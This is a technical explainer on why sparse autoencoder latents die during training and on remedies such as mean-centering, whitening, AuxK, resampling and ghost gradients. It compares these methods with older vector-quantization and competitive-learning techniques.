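Heavy tails cause an error in the other direction, making the formulas predict too many dead latents. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal over 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so a latent that the ReLU formula counts as dead could still be active on a few unusual inputs. Some ESM3 layers had 5% to 15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than the formula predicts. Heavy tails also make the TopK prediction less accurate. Simon and colleagues report that 83% of latents on ESM3 were dead at initialization. If that figure is for layer 24, their main example, where $\gamma$ is about 8, the prediction of 97% is 14 percentage points too high.

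The choice of $N$ matters less. Raising it from 10,000 to a million raises $C$ only from 3.7 to 4.8.

### Evidence from 19 models

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data. Each input had 50 numbers and was the sum of five directions out of 100, plus a constant added to one of the numbers. Increasing that constant always increased the number of dead latents. So did reducing the variation while holding the mean fixed, which supports the claim that the ratio of the mean to the variation matters, not either one alone.

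They then measured 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. With no fitted parameters, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that layers with a higher $\gamma$ always had a higher death rate. Layers of the same model resemble each other, so these results are weaker evidence than 454 independent tests would be, but the relationship also held within model families.

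The result depends on rescaling every activation to the same length before computing $\gamma$, as the researchers did. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a large image model, was −0.61, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The rescaling is justified because multiplying an activation by a positive number multiplies all its pre-activations equally and leaves the winners unchanged. It still matters when using $\gamma$ as a diagnostic, because on some DINOv3-7B layers the rescaled value was more than 16 times the raw one.

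### Two speeds of recovery

A latent that starts dead can recover, but only after something else changes, because its own encoder vector and bias get no gradient from the reconstruction error. Simon and colleagues found that the two kinds of dead latent recover at very different speeds on artificial data with $\gamma = 20$.

Most latents that were dead because TopK did not select them revived within about 200,000 training steps. The latents in the top $k$ at the start point roughly along the mean, and they quickly learn to reconstruct it by becoming more active. Once they can reconstruct it, their activations fall again, and other latents can enter the top $k$ with lower activations.

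Latents that were dead by ReLU took far longer to revive, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. Only the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, which Simon and colleagues call the bias, can revive them, because it cancels their negative shift as it approaches $\mu$. To confirm this, the researchers froze the bias at its starting value. Latents dead by TopK revived almost as before, while those that had started dead by ReLU stayed dead. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the two kinds of death are separate processes.

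The bias learns the mean slowly. At $\gamma$ up to 5, it got about 99% of the way to the mean within 200,000 steps, but at 30 and above it got only 50% to 70% of the way in 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents stayed dead. The gradient of an encoder weight includes the input as a factor, so it grows with the size of the mean, but the gradient of the bias doesn't. The active latents therefore learn the mean first, which removes most of the error the bias would have learned from. With all the other weights frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, while in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

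Recovery therefore depends on the length of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. Activations in AlphaFold3 and in layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and SAEs trained on them started with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. A rough calculation shows why the AlphaFold3 latents don't recover. Optimizers like Adam move each parameter by about the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.001, the highest the researchers tried, 100,000 steps can move one entry of the bias by about 100.

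### What an auxiliary loss repairs

The usual remedy for dead latents in TopK SAEs is AuxK, an extra loss that trains them to reconstruct what the active latents missed. But AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input still gets no gradient. AuxK also didn't make the bias learn any faster in Simon and colleagues' experiments.

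Its benefit came from preventing new deaths. When the active latents shrink and make room in the top $k$, some of them fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. The researchers call this collateral death, and it gets worse as $\gamma$ rises. At $\gamma = 14$, the share of latents dead by TopK fell by 52 percentage points during this phase, while the share dead by ReLU rose by 15. At $\gamma = 30$, the first fell by 32 points and the second rose by 31, so the total hardly changed. On layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, the first fell by 79 points and the second rose by 76. Plots of the total number of dead latents don't show this shift from one kind of death to the other.

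AuxK gives latents dead by TopK a gradient during this phase, which helps them settle above zero. On the artificial data, it almost eliminated collateral death up to $\gamma = 20$ but had little effect at $\gamma = 30$, where most latents dead by ReLU had been dead from the start.

This doesn't establish a fixed limit beyond which AuxK fails, because training length and learning rate evidently matter too. In another experiment on artificial data, with $\gamma = 40$, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to zero, but only after about 800,000 steps. In a sweep of learning rates at the same $\gamma$, it left more than 84% of latents dead at every rate except the highest.

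The number of latents and the choice of $k$ also affect how well AuxK works. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs with AuxK on a weather-forecasting network and reports that those with a smaller $k$ took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when they had many latents. Some never got 90% of their latents active. The TopK formula gives one possible reason, since a smaller $k/n$ raises the threshold $t_k$, but the paper's explanation doesn't include $\gamma$.

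### Subtracting the mean

Because the bias can take too long to learn the mean, mean-centering sets it to the mean at the start, which removes the shift from every pre-activation before the first training step. This reduced the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. In training on layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents ended up dead with no remedy and about 25% with AuxK. With mean-centering, the share stayed near zero throughout.

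The extra latents were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts, such as features of a protein's structure, had a latent that detected them well. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents had such latents for 100 concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents had them for 73. On artificial data, where the true directions are known, centering raised the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its best-matching latent from 0.38 to 0.97.

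The choice of center can greatly affect how many latents are dead. On four of the 19 models, a few activations are so large that they pull the average away from where most of the data lie. In layer 3 of DINOv3-B, for example, 58% of latents were dead without centering and 92% after subtracting the average. No latents were dead after subtracting the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the activations) instead. The researchers recommend the geometric median for this reason, and they needed only 500 tokens to estimate it.

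Anthropic's researchers had already set the bias to the mean in their 2023 SAEs, though they left the step out of later ones, and Gao and colleagues remarked only that it helped training. Simon and colleagues added an explanation of when the step matters. It changed little on models with a low $\gamma$, such as GPT-2.

Centering also can't prevent latents from dying later. A ReLU SAE trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a very strong L1 penalty started with no dead latents but ended with about 80% dead. JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and on Evo1, a model of DNA, had no dead latents after centering, but only because they weren't sparse enough, using more than 640 latents per input when the target was 64.

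### When the data vary in only a few directions

On Evo1, centering wasn't enough for TopK either. It reduced the share of dead latents at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Just 4 of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations hold 99% of the variance. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the component with direction $v_j$, the variance of a latent's signal is

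$$\sum_j \lambda_j\,(w_i \cdot v_j)^2.$$

When a few of the $\lambda_j$ are far larger than the rest, latents that happen to align with those components have much larger scores and take nearly all the places in the top $k$. A latent that follows the same component more weakly peaks on the same inputs as the stronger ones, so its score can vary considerably without ever reaching the top $k$.

Whitening removes this imbalance by rescaling the components to equal variance. It brought the initial death rate to zero on every model in the study. On Evo1, partial whitening was enough. The death rate fell steadily as the researchers evened out the variances, and reached zero at about 60% of full whitening on their scale. Rescaling each of the original numbers separately reduced it only to 49%, because the imbalance lies in how the numbers vary together. The drawback is that whitening changes what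 counts as an error, so reconstructing the directions in which the activations barely vary matters as much as reconstructing those in which they vary most.

Active Subspace Initialization changes the SAE's starting weights rather than the data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) developed it for the outputs of attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports that these outputs vary in fewer directions than activations elsewhere in the same model, and that SAEs trained on them had many more dead latents. The method projects each latent's random starting vector onto the leading principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. For an SAE with a million latents on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

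Part of that drop came from the optimizer, which Wang and colleagues changed to SparseAdam. SparseAdam doesn't update a latent's momentum while the latent is inactive. With the new initialization alone, many latents at this scale were still dead, more than with AuxK, although the reconstruction was better. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how low-rank activations lead to dead latents.

The unequal competition that Simon and colleagues describe could be the missing mechanism, but it isn't clear that it applies. They found substantial deaths after centering only where the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the data really use, was below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues put attention outputs at about 60%. Simon and colleagues compute the measure from variances and Wang and colleagues from standard deviations, so data with standard deviations of 3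 and 1 along two directions have an effective rank of 1.38 by the first method and 1.75 by the second. This explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Some of the deaths on attention outputs could instead come from the mean, since the encoder Wang and colleagues describe doesn't subtract an offset.

On Evo1, Active Subspace Initialization worked only when it used one or two components. With so few components, every latent starts on the same line or plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

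### Correlated features as a rival explanation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents to correlations between the dictionary vectors. When these vectors are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can greatly change which sparse code is best under an L1 penalty. A single linear layer followed by a ReLU can't reproduce such jumps, so some latents get stuck with negative pre-activations.

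They tested this on artificial data in which each true feature mixed its own random direction with one shared direction. With no shared part, all the SAEs worked reasonably well. With a large shared part, more than 95% of a TopK SAE's latents were dead. But the shared part may also have changed the data's mean, so this is weaker evidence for their account than it looks. If the features' coefficients are positive, as an SAE's are, the shared parts add up. With 16 active features per input, as in their experiment, and equal coefficients, $\gamma$ is about 12. By Simon and colleagues' formula, a value that large would be enough to make nearly all the latents dead at initialization. Repeating the experiment on centered data would separate the two explanations.

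Their results on Llama 3.1 8B are harder to dismiss. With 131,072 latents and no auxiliary loss, a TopK SAE left 80% to 88% of them dead. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but those models were much smaller. Chaudhry and colleagues reduced the death rate to between 39% and 55% with a different sparsity penalty, but their SAEs were much less accurate, explaining 20% to 47% of the variance, compared with 51% to 66% for TopK. They suspect that some of the remaining dead latents are inactive only because training was too short to reach rare features. Gao and colleagues reported up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. If those runs were centered like their others, this also suggests another cause in large SAEs.

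### How much of this is the old lesson?

Latents in a TopK SAE can be dead at initialization, much as Rumelhart and Zipser described for competitive learning units. When $\gamma$ is high, all the activations point in nearly the same direction. Random encoder vectors point in all directions, so the few closest to the activations win every time. Mean-centering resembles Hecht-Nielsen's method, since both move the data toward the units. Hecht-Nielsen moved the inputs back to their true positions during training, whereas a centered SAE can keep its activations centered because it adds the mean back after decoding.

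The most common of the old remedies is to start the code vectors at data points, but to use it in an SAE we first have to subtract the mean from the activations. If we start k-means this way, adding 1,000 to every input changes nothing, because the code vectors move with the data. An SAE's latents are directions measured from $b_{\text{pre}}$, so the same change can leave most of them inactive. Copying their starting directions from uncentered activations wouldn't help much. The cosine similarity between two typical activations is about $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, which is 0.98 at $\gamma = 8$, so the latents would start close to the data but would all detect nearly the same thing.

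The older work also offers little guidance on how dead units recover. In ordinary competitive learning, a dead unit can win only if its rivals move away from some of the data. In an SAE, a dead latent can also recover when the bias shifts all the data at once, and how long that takes depends on the scale of the activations. The geometry of nearest units gives no reason to expect that two layers with the same initial death rate could end up with very different rates.

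## Does moving dead latents to badly reconstructed inputs work?

An obvious remedy for a dead latent or unit is to move it to inputs that the others represent badly. Vector quantization researchers have done this since 1980. Moving an unused code vector can't increase the distortion, because every input still goes to its nearest code vector and now has one more to choose from. SAEs don't have this guarantee. Anthropic's researchers found that relocation, which they called resampling, improved their early SAEs but also made the loss jump, and later work has often used other remedies.

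### Splitting code vectors

Linde and colleagues grow a codebook from a single code vector:

1. Place one code vector at the mean of the data.
2. Replace every code vector $c$ with two, $c + e$ and $c - e$, where $e$ is a small fixed vector.
3. Run the usual loop of assigning inputs and averaging until it converges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the codebook is large enough.

For the inputs 0, 1, 9 and 10, the first code vector is at 5. With $e = 0.1$, it splits into 4.9 and 5.1, which move to 0.5 and 9.5. The next split gives 0.4, 0.6, 9.4 and 9.6, which move to the four inputs.

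Splitting rarely creates a dead code vector because the border between $c + e$ and $c - e$ passes through the mean of the cell's inputs. If some inputs lie on one side of the mean, others must lie on the other side. The exception is a cell whose inputs don't vary in the direction of $e$. Splitting is wasteful, though, because it gives each cell a second code vector regardless of its error, even if all its inputs are identical.

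Cells can still become empty later. Linde and colleagues list several options for when this happens: delete the code vector, leave it where it was, move it into another cell, or rerun the algorithm from a different start. They had no empty cells in their examples, so they didn't compare these options.

### Moving the least useful code vector

Fritzke (1997), in *The LBG-U Method for Vector Quantization*, turned relocation into a systematic search. (LBG stands for Linde, Buzo and Gray, and U for utility.) The utility of a code vector is the amount by which the total error would rise without it:

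$$U_i = \sum_{x \in S_i} \left( \lVert x - c_{\text{second}}(x) \rVert^2 - \lVert x - c_i \rVert^2 \right),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of inputs that $c_i$ wins and $c_{\text{second}}(x)$ is the second-nearest code vector to $x$. A dead code vector has a utility of zero. Each time LBG converges, the method moves the code vector with the lowest utility next to the one whose cell has the largest total error, and runs LBG again.

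Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 10, 12, 20 and 22, and LBG has converged with code vectors at 0, 1 and 16. The total error is 104, all of it in the third cell. The first two code vectors each have a utility of 1, because removing either would send its input to the other and add 1 to the error. If we move the one at 0 to 16.1 and run LBG again, the code vectors settle at 0.5, 11 and 21, and the error falls to 4.5. No code vector was dead before the move, so a rule that moves only dead ones would have changed nothing.

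Moving a live code vector can increase the error, so LBG-U accepts a new codebook only if it has lower error than the last. This also guarantees that the search ends. On artificial data, LBG-U had significantly lower error than LBG with a modest increase in computation. Fritzke (2017), in *The k-means-u\* algorithm*, found that this kind of search sometimes stopped when the result could still clearly be improved. Allowing a few retries after a failed move often improved the result.

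In Patanè and Russo's enhanced LBG of 2001, a code vector's utility is instead the distortion in its cell divided by the average distortion over all cells. The method tries to move code vectors from cells with a utility below 1 to cells with a utility above 1. A code vector with low utility may still be needed where it is. One that sits exactly on a thousand identical inputs, far from everything else, has a utility of zero, but moving it away would greatly increase the distortion. Enhanced LBG therefore estimates how each move would change the distortion in the cells involved and makes only the moves that reduce it.

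Moving several code vectors at once is riskier. In the example above, removing the code vector at either 0 or 1 would raise the squared error by 1, but removing both would raise it by 481, because their inputs would go to the code vector at 16. *Breathing K-Means* (Fritzke, 2020) changes several at once, repeatedly adding code vectors where the error is large and removing those with low utility. On average, the method improved significantly on greedy k-means++, the default in the widely used software library scikit-learn.

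### Drawing inputs by their error

K-means++, which Arthur and Vassilvitskii published in 2007, uses errors to choose the starting code vectors. It places the first at a randomly chosen input. It then draws each further one from the inputs with probability

$$p(x) = \frac{D(x)^2}{\sum_{x'} D(x')^2},$$

where $D(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest code vector chosen so far. The method recalculates these distances after every draw, so inputs close to a new code vector become unlikely choices. For a codebook of size $N$, the expected distortion is at most $8(\ln N + 2)$ times the lowest possible. This is a loose guarantee, about 71 times the minimum for 1,024 code vectors, but ordinary k-means has no such guarantee at all.

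The greedy version draws several candidates at each step and keeps the one that reduces the total error most. This gives some protection against outliers, because a code vector placed on an isolated input reduces the error on that input but on almost no others.

### Replacing atoms in K-SVD

K-SVD, the dictionary learning method of Aharon and colleagues, brought relocation to sparse coding, where dictionary vectors are often called atoms. If too few inputs use an atom, K-SVD can replace it with the input that the dictionary represents worst, rescaled to length 1. It can also replace one of two nearly parallel atoms, which removes duplicates like those in the LBG-U example.

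Replacing rarely used atoms makes sense if all atoms should be about equally important, as Aharon and colleagues assume. This assumption fits language models poorly, since some of their features are thousands of times rarer than others. The rule could therefore remove useful latents.

### Anthropic's procedure

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which Anthropic's researchers published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes SAEs trained on a language model with a single layer. They were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and training took a million steps with 8,192 activations per step. The resampling procedure was as follows:

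1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not been active in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each of these inputs a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, rescale it to length 1, and use it as the latent's decoder vector.
5. Rescale the same input to 20% of the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and use it as the encoder vector. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
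6. Reset the optimizer's stored values for every weight and bias that has changed.

The short encoder vector and zero bias are meant to make the latent respond weakly at first, and only to inputs like the one it came from, so that it disturbs the rest of the SAE as little as possible. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent also has a threshold that may need resetting.

The test for dead latents covers about 102 million inputs, ten times the window that Gao and colleagues used, but it still misses many useless latents. Anthropic's researchers found a large group of latents that were each active on only about one input in 10 million, and they could interpret almost none of them. Such a latent would be active about ten times during the window, so the test would almost never count it as dead. LBG-U measures a code vector's utility by how much the vector reduces the error, not by how often it wins, and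 a similar measure for latents could have identified this group.

### How strongly the two rules favor outliers

K-means++ weights each input by its squared distance from the nearest code vector. Anthropic's procedure weights each input by the square of the SAE's loss. If we ignore the L1 penalty, that loss is already the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction, so the weights are the fourth power of that distance.

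Suppose an SAE's reconstructions miss 900 common inputs by a distance of 1, 99 inputs on a rare subject by 2, and a single outlier by 10. The table shows the chance that one draw comes from each group.

| Inputs | Equal weights | Squared distance (k-means++) | Squared loss (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 common | 90% | 64% | 7% |
| 99 rare | 9.9% | 28% | 13% |
| 1 outlier | 0.1% | 7% | 80% |

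Without the outlier, Anthropic's rule would draw from the rare subject 64% of the time, compared with 31% for the k-means++ weights. Inputs from the rare subject are presumably what the procedure is meant to find, but when the outlier is included, most of the draws are wasted on it.

The waste gets worse with many dead latents, because Anthropic's procedure doesn't update the probabilities between draws. If 20 latents are dead, about 16 will point at the outlier. K-means++ would place at most one code vector there, since the outlier's distance drops to zero once it is chosen. LBG-U and enhanced LBG compare total errors over whole cells, which also limits the influence of a single input. If each group had its own cell, the totals would be 900, 396 and 100, and the outlier would come last. K-SVD chooses the worst-represented input, so it would pick the outlier first.

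An ordinary input can have a large loss just because its activation has a large norm. If one activation has twice the norm of another and the SAE reconstructs both with the same relative error, the larger one has four times the loss and 16 times the chance of being drawn. Anthropic's description of the procedure doesn't discuss outliers, so it is unclear how often this happened in practice.

### Pointing latents at what the SAE missed

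A version of resampling used in 2026 avoids the bias toward outliers by drawing all inputs with equal probability. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents to study whether different models represent the same data in similar ways. Every 2,500 steps during the first 80% of training, they gave new weights to all latents that had not been active since the last check. For each dead latent, they drew one input and computed the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The new decoder vector was $r$ rescaled to length 1, and the new encoder vector was a tenth of that, with a bias of zero.

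K-means has to place a code vector at the input itself, because a single code vector must reconstruct the whole input. An SAE can add a latent to those already active, so the new latent only needs to supply what is missing. If the decoder vector $d$ has length 1 and the other latents stay as they are, the new latent can reduce the squared error on that input by at most $(d \cdot r)^2$. Pointing $d$ along the residual removes the whole error. Pointing it along $x$ removes only a fraction

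$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

of the error, if $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$ and the residual is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as it is when the active latents have their best possible values. For an SAE that already explains 90% of an input's squared length, this fraction is 10%.

An L1 penalty is another reason to avoid copying whole inputs, because it favors keeping a latent that has memorized a combination, even if we want to find its components. Two latents along the axes reconstruct $(3, 4)$ with values of 3 and 4, so the penalty applies to a sum of 7. A latent that points directly at $(3, 4)$ needs a value of only 5.

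The residual may combine several features that the SAE missed, or be mostly noise, rather than match a single feature. In either case, further training has to turn the latent toward something useful.

A short encoder vector also works less well in a TopK SAE than in a ReLU SAE. Under ReLU, a weak response is enough for a latent to start learning, but under TopK its pre-activation must also be among the $k$ largest. In the toy SAE with $k = 2$, the input $(3, 0.5, 2)$ left a residual of $(0, 0.5, 0)$. The procedure would give a dead latent the decoder vector $(0, 1, 0)$ and the encoder vector $(0, 0.1, 0)$. Its pre-activation on this input would be 0.05, far below the top two of 3 and 2, so it would stay dead. The problem is probably less severe in the SAEs of Bangachev and colleagues, who used a $k$ of 32, 64 or 128, because the weakest of the selected latents may have quite a low pre-activation.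 They don't report how many of the moved latents became active.

### Why the loss jumps

Anthropic's researchers report that resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and that resampling too often made training diverge. In vector quantization, a moved code vector replaces an input's old one only if it is closer to the input. A ReLU latent has no such check, so it adds to the reconstruction of every input that gives it a positive pre-activation, whether or not this reduces the error.

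Suppose an SAE has $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$, its live encoder vectors have an average length of 1, and it reconstructs $x$ as $0.95x$. A resampled latent that points at $x$ activates at $0.2\lVert x \rVert$, so the reconstruction becomes $1.15x$ and the squared error is nine times as large. Ten latents resampled from nearly identical inputs would add $2x$. Anthropic's rule tends to choose the same few inputs repeatedly, which makes such overlap more likely.

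The optimizer may also contribute. Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square both start at zero, and Adam corrects for this using a count of the steps. If moving a latent resets its averages to zero but not the count, the correction is too small. With Adam's usual settings, the first step is then about 3.2 times the learning rate. If the gradient stays constant, the steps grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen updates. Anthropic's procedure doesn't specify whether to reset the count.

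Temporarily reducing the learning rate would counteract both effects. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a LessWrong post about another one-layer model, recommends lowering it after each resampling and then gradually raising it again. The post ranks this third in importance, after the number of latents and resampling itself.

### Do moved latents stay alive?

According to Anthropic's researchers, resampling increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable and reduced the total loss. It worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that the benefit depends on where the latents are moved, not just on resetting them. But the researchers describe the evidence for their training choices as intuition and anecdote, without rigorous ablations (experiments that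 remove one component at a time). The LessWrong ranking is also a best guess, based on sparsity and on how well the language model performs with the SAE's reconstructions, and its author warns that neither measures interpretability.

Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of dead latents before and after each resampling, or the share of moved latents that died again. Anthropic found that more latents died when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, the data were too repetitive or training went on too long. Moving a latent changes none of these, so some moved latents probably died again. The last resampling came after a tenth of the training steps, so any latent that died in the remaining 900,000 steps stayed dead unless it recovered by itself.

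Moved latents could also join the group that is almost never active. A follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that the latents in this group never found a useful decoder direction. They make the reconstruction worse when they are active, so training pushes their activations down until they almost never activate. The same could happen to a latent that starts from an outlier, because it may have little to contribute on ordinary inputs. There would then be fewer dead latents but no additional useful ones.

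### Why later work often dropped resampling

Computation can't be the main reason, because Anthropic's four loss calculations used about 3.3 million inputs in total, or 0.04% of the number used in training. But the procedure has many settings, including the schedule, the window, the sampling rule and the length of the new encoder vectors, and a bad choice can destabilize training. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues updates dead latents slightly at every step, without sudden changes to the weights.

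An SAE that starts well, for example with mean-centering, also has fewer dead latents to move. Simon and colleagues compared mean-centering with an auxiliary loss but didn't test resampling. If the mean is large and the SAE hasn't subtracted it, resampling would probably work poorly, because the moved latents would all point in nearly the same direction. Bangachev and colleagues set the offset to the mean at the start, so they only had to resample latents that were dead for other reasons.

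The older methods include possible improvements that neither SAE procedure uses, such as recalculating the errors after each draw, as k-means++ does. Testing every move before accepting it, as LBG-U does, would be much harder. An SAE with 10,000 dead latents would need 10 million training steps to try them one at a time for 1,000 steps each, ten times the length of Anthropic's run. Moving them in groups would take fewer steps, but a group could contain both good and bad moves, and the change in loss wouldn't distinguish them.

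## Does it help to let losing units learn too?

Resampling moves a dead latent in one jump, whereas letting units also learn from the inputs they lose moves a dead unit toward the data gradually. In competitive learning, this rescues units that start far from the data, but it also pulls working units away from the inputs they represent. SAE researchers mostly avoid this problem by giving the extra training only to dead latents, and only on what the active latents failed to reconstruct.

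### Leaky learning

Rumelhart and Zipser used leaky learning to revive the dead units in their letter experiments. The winner moves toward the input at the usual rate $\epsilon_w$, and every loser moves toward it at a rate $\epsilon_l$ about ten times smaller:

$$\Delta w_i = \begin{cases} \epsilon_w\,(x - w_i) & \text{if unit } i \text{ wins} \\ \epsilon_l\,(x - w_i) & \text{if unit } i \text{ loses.} \end{cases}$$

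A unit that never wins moves a little toward every input, so it drifts to the average of the data. If it starts to win inputs there, it then learns by ordinary competition. But it may not win any. If half the inputs are at 0, half are at 10, and a live unit sits near each group, a dead unit drifts to 5 and stays dead because every input is closer to a live unit.

The leak also affects live units. Suppose $n$ units each win an equal share of the inputs, and let $\rho = \epsilon_l/\epsilon_w$. Each unit settles between the mean of the inputs it wins and the mean of the inputs it loses. The fraction of the way it moves toward the second mean is

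$$\frac{\rho\,(n-1)}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and two units, this is 9%, so the live units in the example settle at about 0.9 and 9.1. With ten units it is 47%, and with 1,000 units it is 99%, because each unit loses 999 times for every win. Rumelhart and Zipser said that leaky learning doesn't change their analysis if $\rho$ is small enough, and their letter experiments began with groups of only two units. In a network as large as an SAE, $\rho$ would have to be far smaller than $1/n$.

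### Neighborhoods and neural gas

Kohonen's self-organizing map, from 1982, shares each input with fewer units. The units have fixed places on a grid, usually two-dimensional, and the weights of the winner and its grid neighbors move toward the input. A unit that never wins therefore still learns when a neighbor wins. The neighborhood starts wide and shrinks during training. But the grid keeps neighboring units close together even if the data form separate clusters, which can leave some units in the gaps between them.

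Neural gas, which Martinetz, Berkovich and Schulten developed in the early 1990s, has no grid. It ranks all the units by their distance from each input, and the size of the update falls with rank. In different symbols, Claussen and Villmann (2003) give the rule as

$$\Delta w_i = \epsilon\, e^{-r_i/\tau}\,(x - w_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the number of units closer to the input than unit $i$, and $\tau$ controls how widely the units share the input. The winner has rank 0 and moves at the full rate.

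The table shows one step for the three units from the first example of competitive learning, with the input at $(3,1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Unit | Squared distance | Rank | New position, $\tau = 2$ | New position, $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 2 | 0 | (3.90, 1.90) | (3.90, 1.90) |
| (0, 0) | 10 | 1 | (0.18, 0.06) | (0.04, 0.01) |
| (10, 10) | 130 | 2 | (9.74, 9.67) | (9.99, 9.98) |

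With $\tau = 2$, the unit at $(10,10)$ has the smallest rate but moves furthest, because it is furthest from the input. Under ordinary competitive learning, it was dead if all inputs fell between $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$. Here it moves 3.7% of the way towards each input, so it halves its distance to the average input about every 18 inputs and reaches the data within a few dozen.

Neural gas can move distant units because it weights units by rank. A softer competition based on distance, such as the one Mozer considers, gives each unit a weight proportional to $e^{-\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2/T}$. With $T = 2$, the weight of the unit at $(10,10)$ would be about $10^{-28}$ times the winner's, so the unit would be effectively dead. In neural gas, the farthest of three units gets the same weight at any distance.

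### Why the sharing has to shrink

If $\tau$ stays large, neural gas has the same problem as leaky learning. *On the Dynamics of Vector Quantization and Neural Gas* (Witoelar, Biehl and colleagues, 2007) compared rules with and without a shrinking $\tau$, using three units and data from two overlapping clusters, one of which held 75% of the inputs. In the limit of very many dimensions, they could calculate the course of training instead of estimating it from random runs.

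The neural gas rule began with $\tau = 2$ and ended with $\tau = 0.01$. A second rule, linear rank, always gave the three units 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the update. Neural gas started with nearly the same shares, 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, but halfway through training its second-ranked unit learned at less than 0.1% of the winner's rate. Linear rank ended with a clearly higher error. Since the two rules differ mainly in whether the losers' shares shrink, this is good evidence that the sharing has to stop.

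In this simple setting, sharing made training more robust to a bad start but didn't improve the best result it could reach. When the units started near the origin, ordinary winner-take-all learning gave the best results overall. When all three units started far away, on the side of the smaller cluster, winner-take-all learning slowed and lingered near local minima. Neural gas was less affected and reached the same final error.

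A shrinking schedule also requires deciding in advance how long to train. Fritzke's *A Growing Neural Gas Network Learns Topologies* removes the schedule by keeping the learning parameters constant. The network adds units and connections until it performs well enough.

### Ghost gradients

In an SAE, dead latents can learn from the residual instead of the whole input, as in the resampling procedure of Bangachev and colleagues. Jermyn and Templeton, at Anthropic, introduced a gradual method of this kind, called ghost gradients, in January 2024:

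1. Compute the residual $x - \hat{x}$ as usual.
2. Run the dead latents alone, with an exponential in place of the ReLU, and decode the result.
3. Rescale this output to half the length of the residual.
4. Add the squared distance between the output and the residual to the loss, rescaled to match the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss.

The exponential always has a positive slope, so even a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input gets some gradient. If two dead latents match the residual equally well, the one with a pre-activation higher by 1 gets 2.7 times as much gradient. The exponential therefore favors the losers that came closest to winning, somewhat as the ranks in neural gas do.

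An accident at Anthropic suggests that it may help to let more latents learn early in training. According to a follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a bug marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. The researchers compared runs with and without the bug and found that it improved the loss, even excluding the ghost term. Neural gas has a similar schedule, in which every unit learns at first and fewer do later. However, the comparison doesn't show that the bug helped because more latents were learning early.

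The evidence for ghost gradients in general is mixed. The same follow-up reports a big improvement on one-layer models but little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. Another team replicated the method and found it did worse than resampling. According to a later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers had stopped using both methods because less than 1% of their latents were dead at the end of training.

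By then they were starting with no sparsity penalty and raising it to its full value over the first 5% of training. This could be a form of shrinking competition, since a low penalty puts little pressure on latents to go silent. Gao and colleagues used the same warm-up instead of resampling for their ReLU SAEs on GPT-4, and generally had no more dead latents than with TopK. But the warm-up may not be enough in very large SAEs. They note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in an Anthropic SAE from the same year.

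### How AuxK works

AuxK, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, is a simpler relative of ghost gradients. For each input, the SAE takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations and asks them to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

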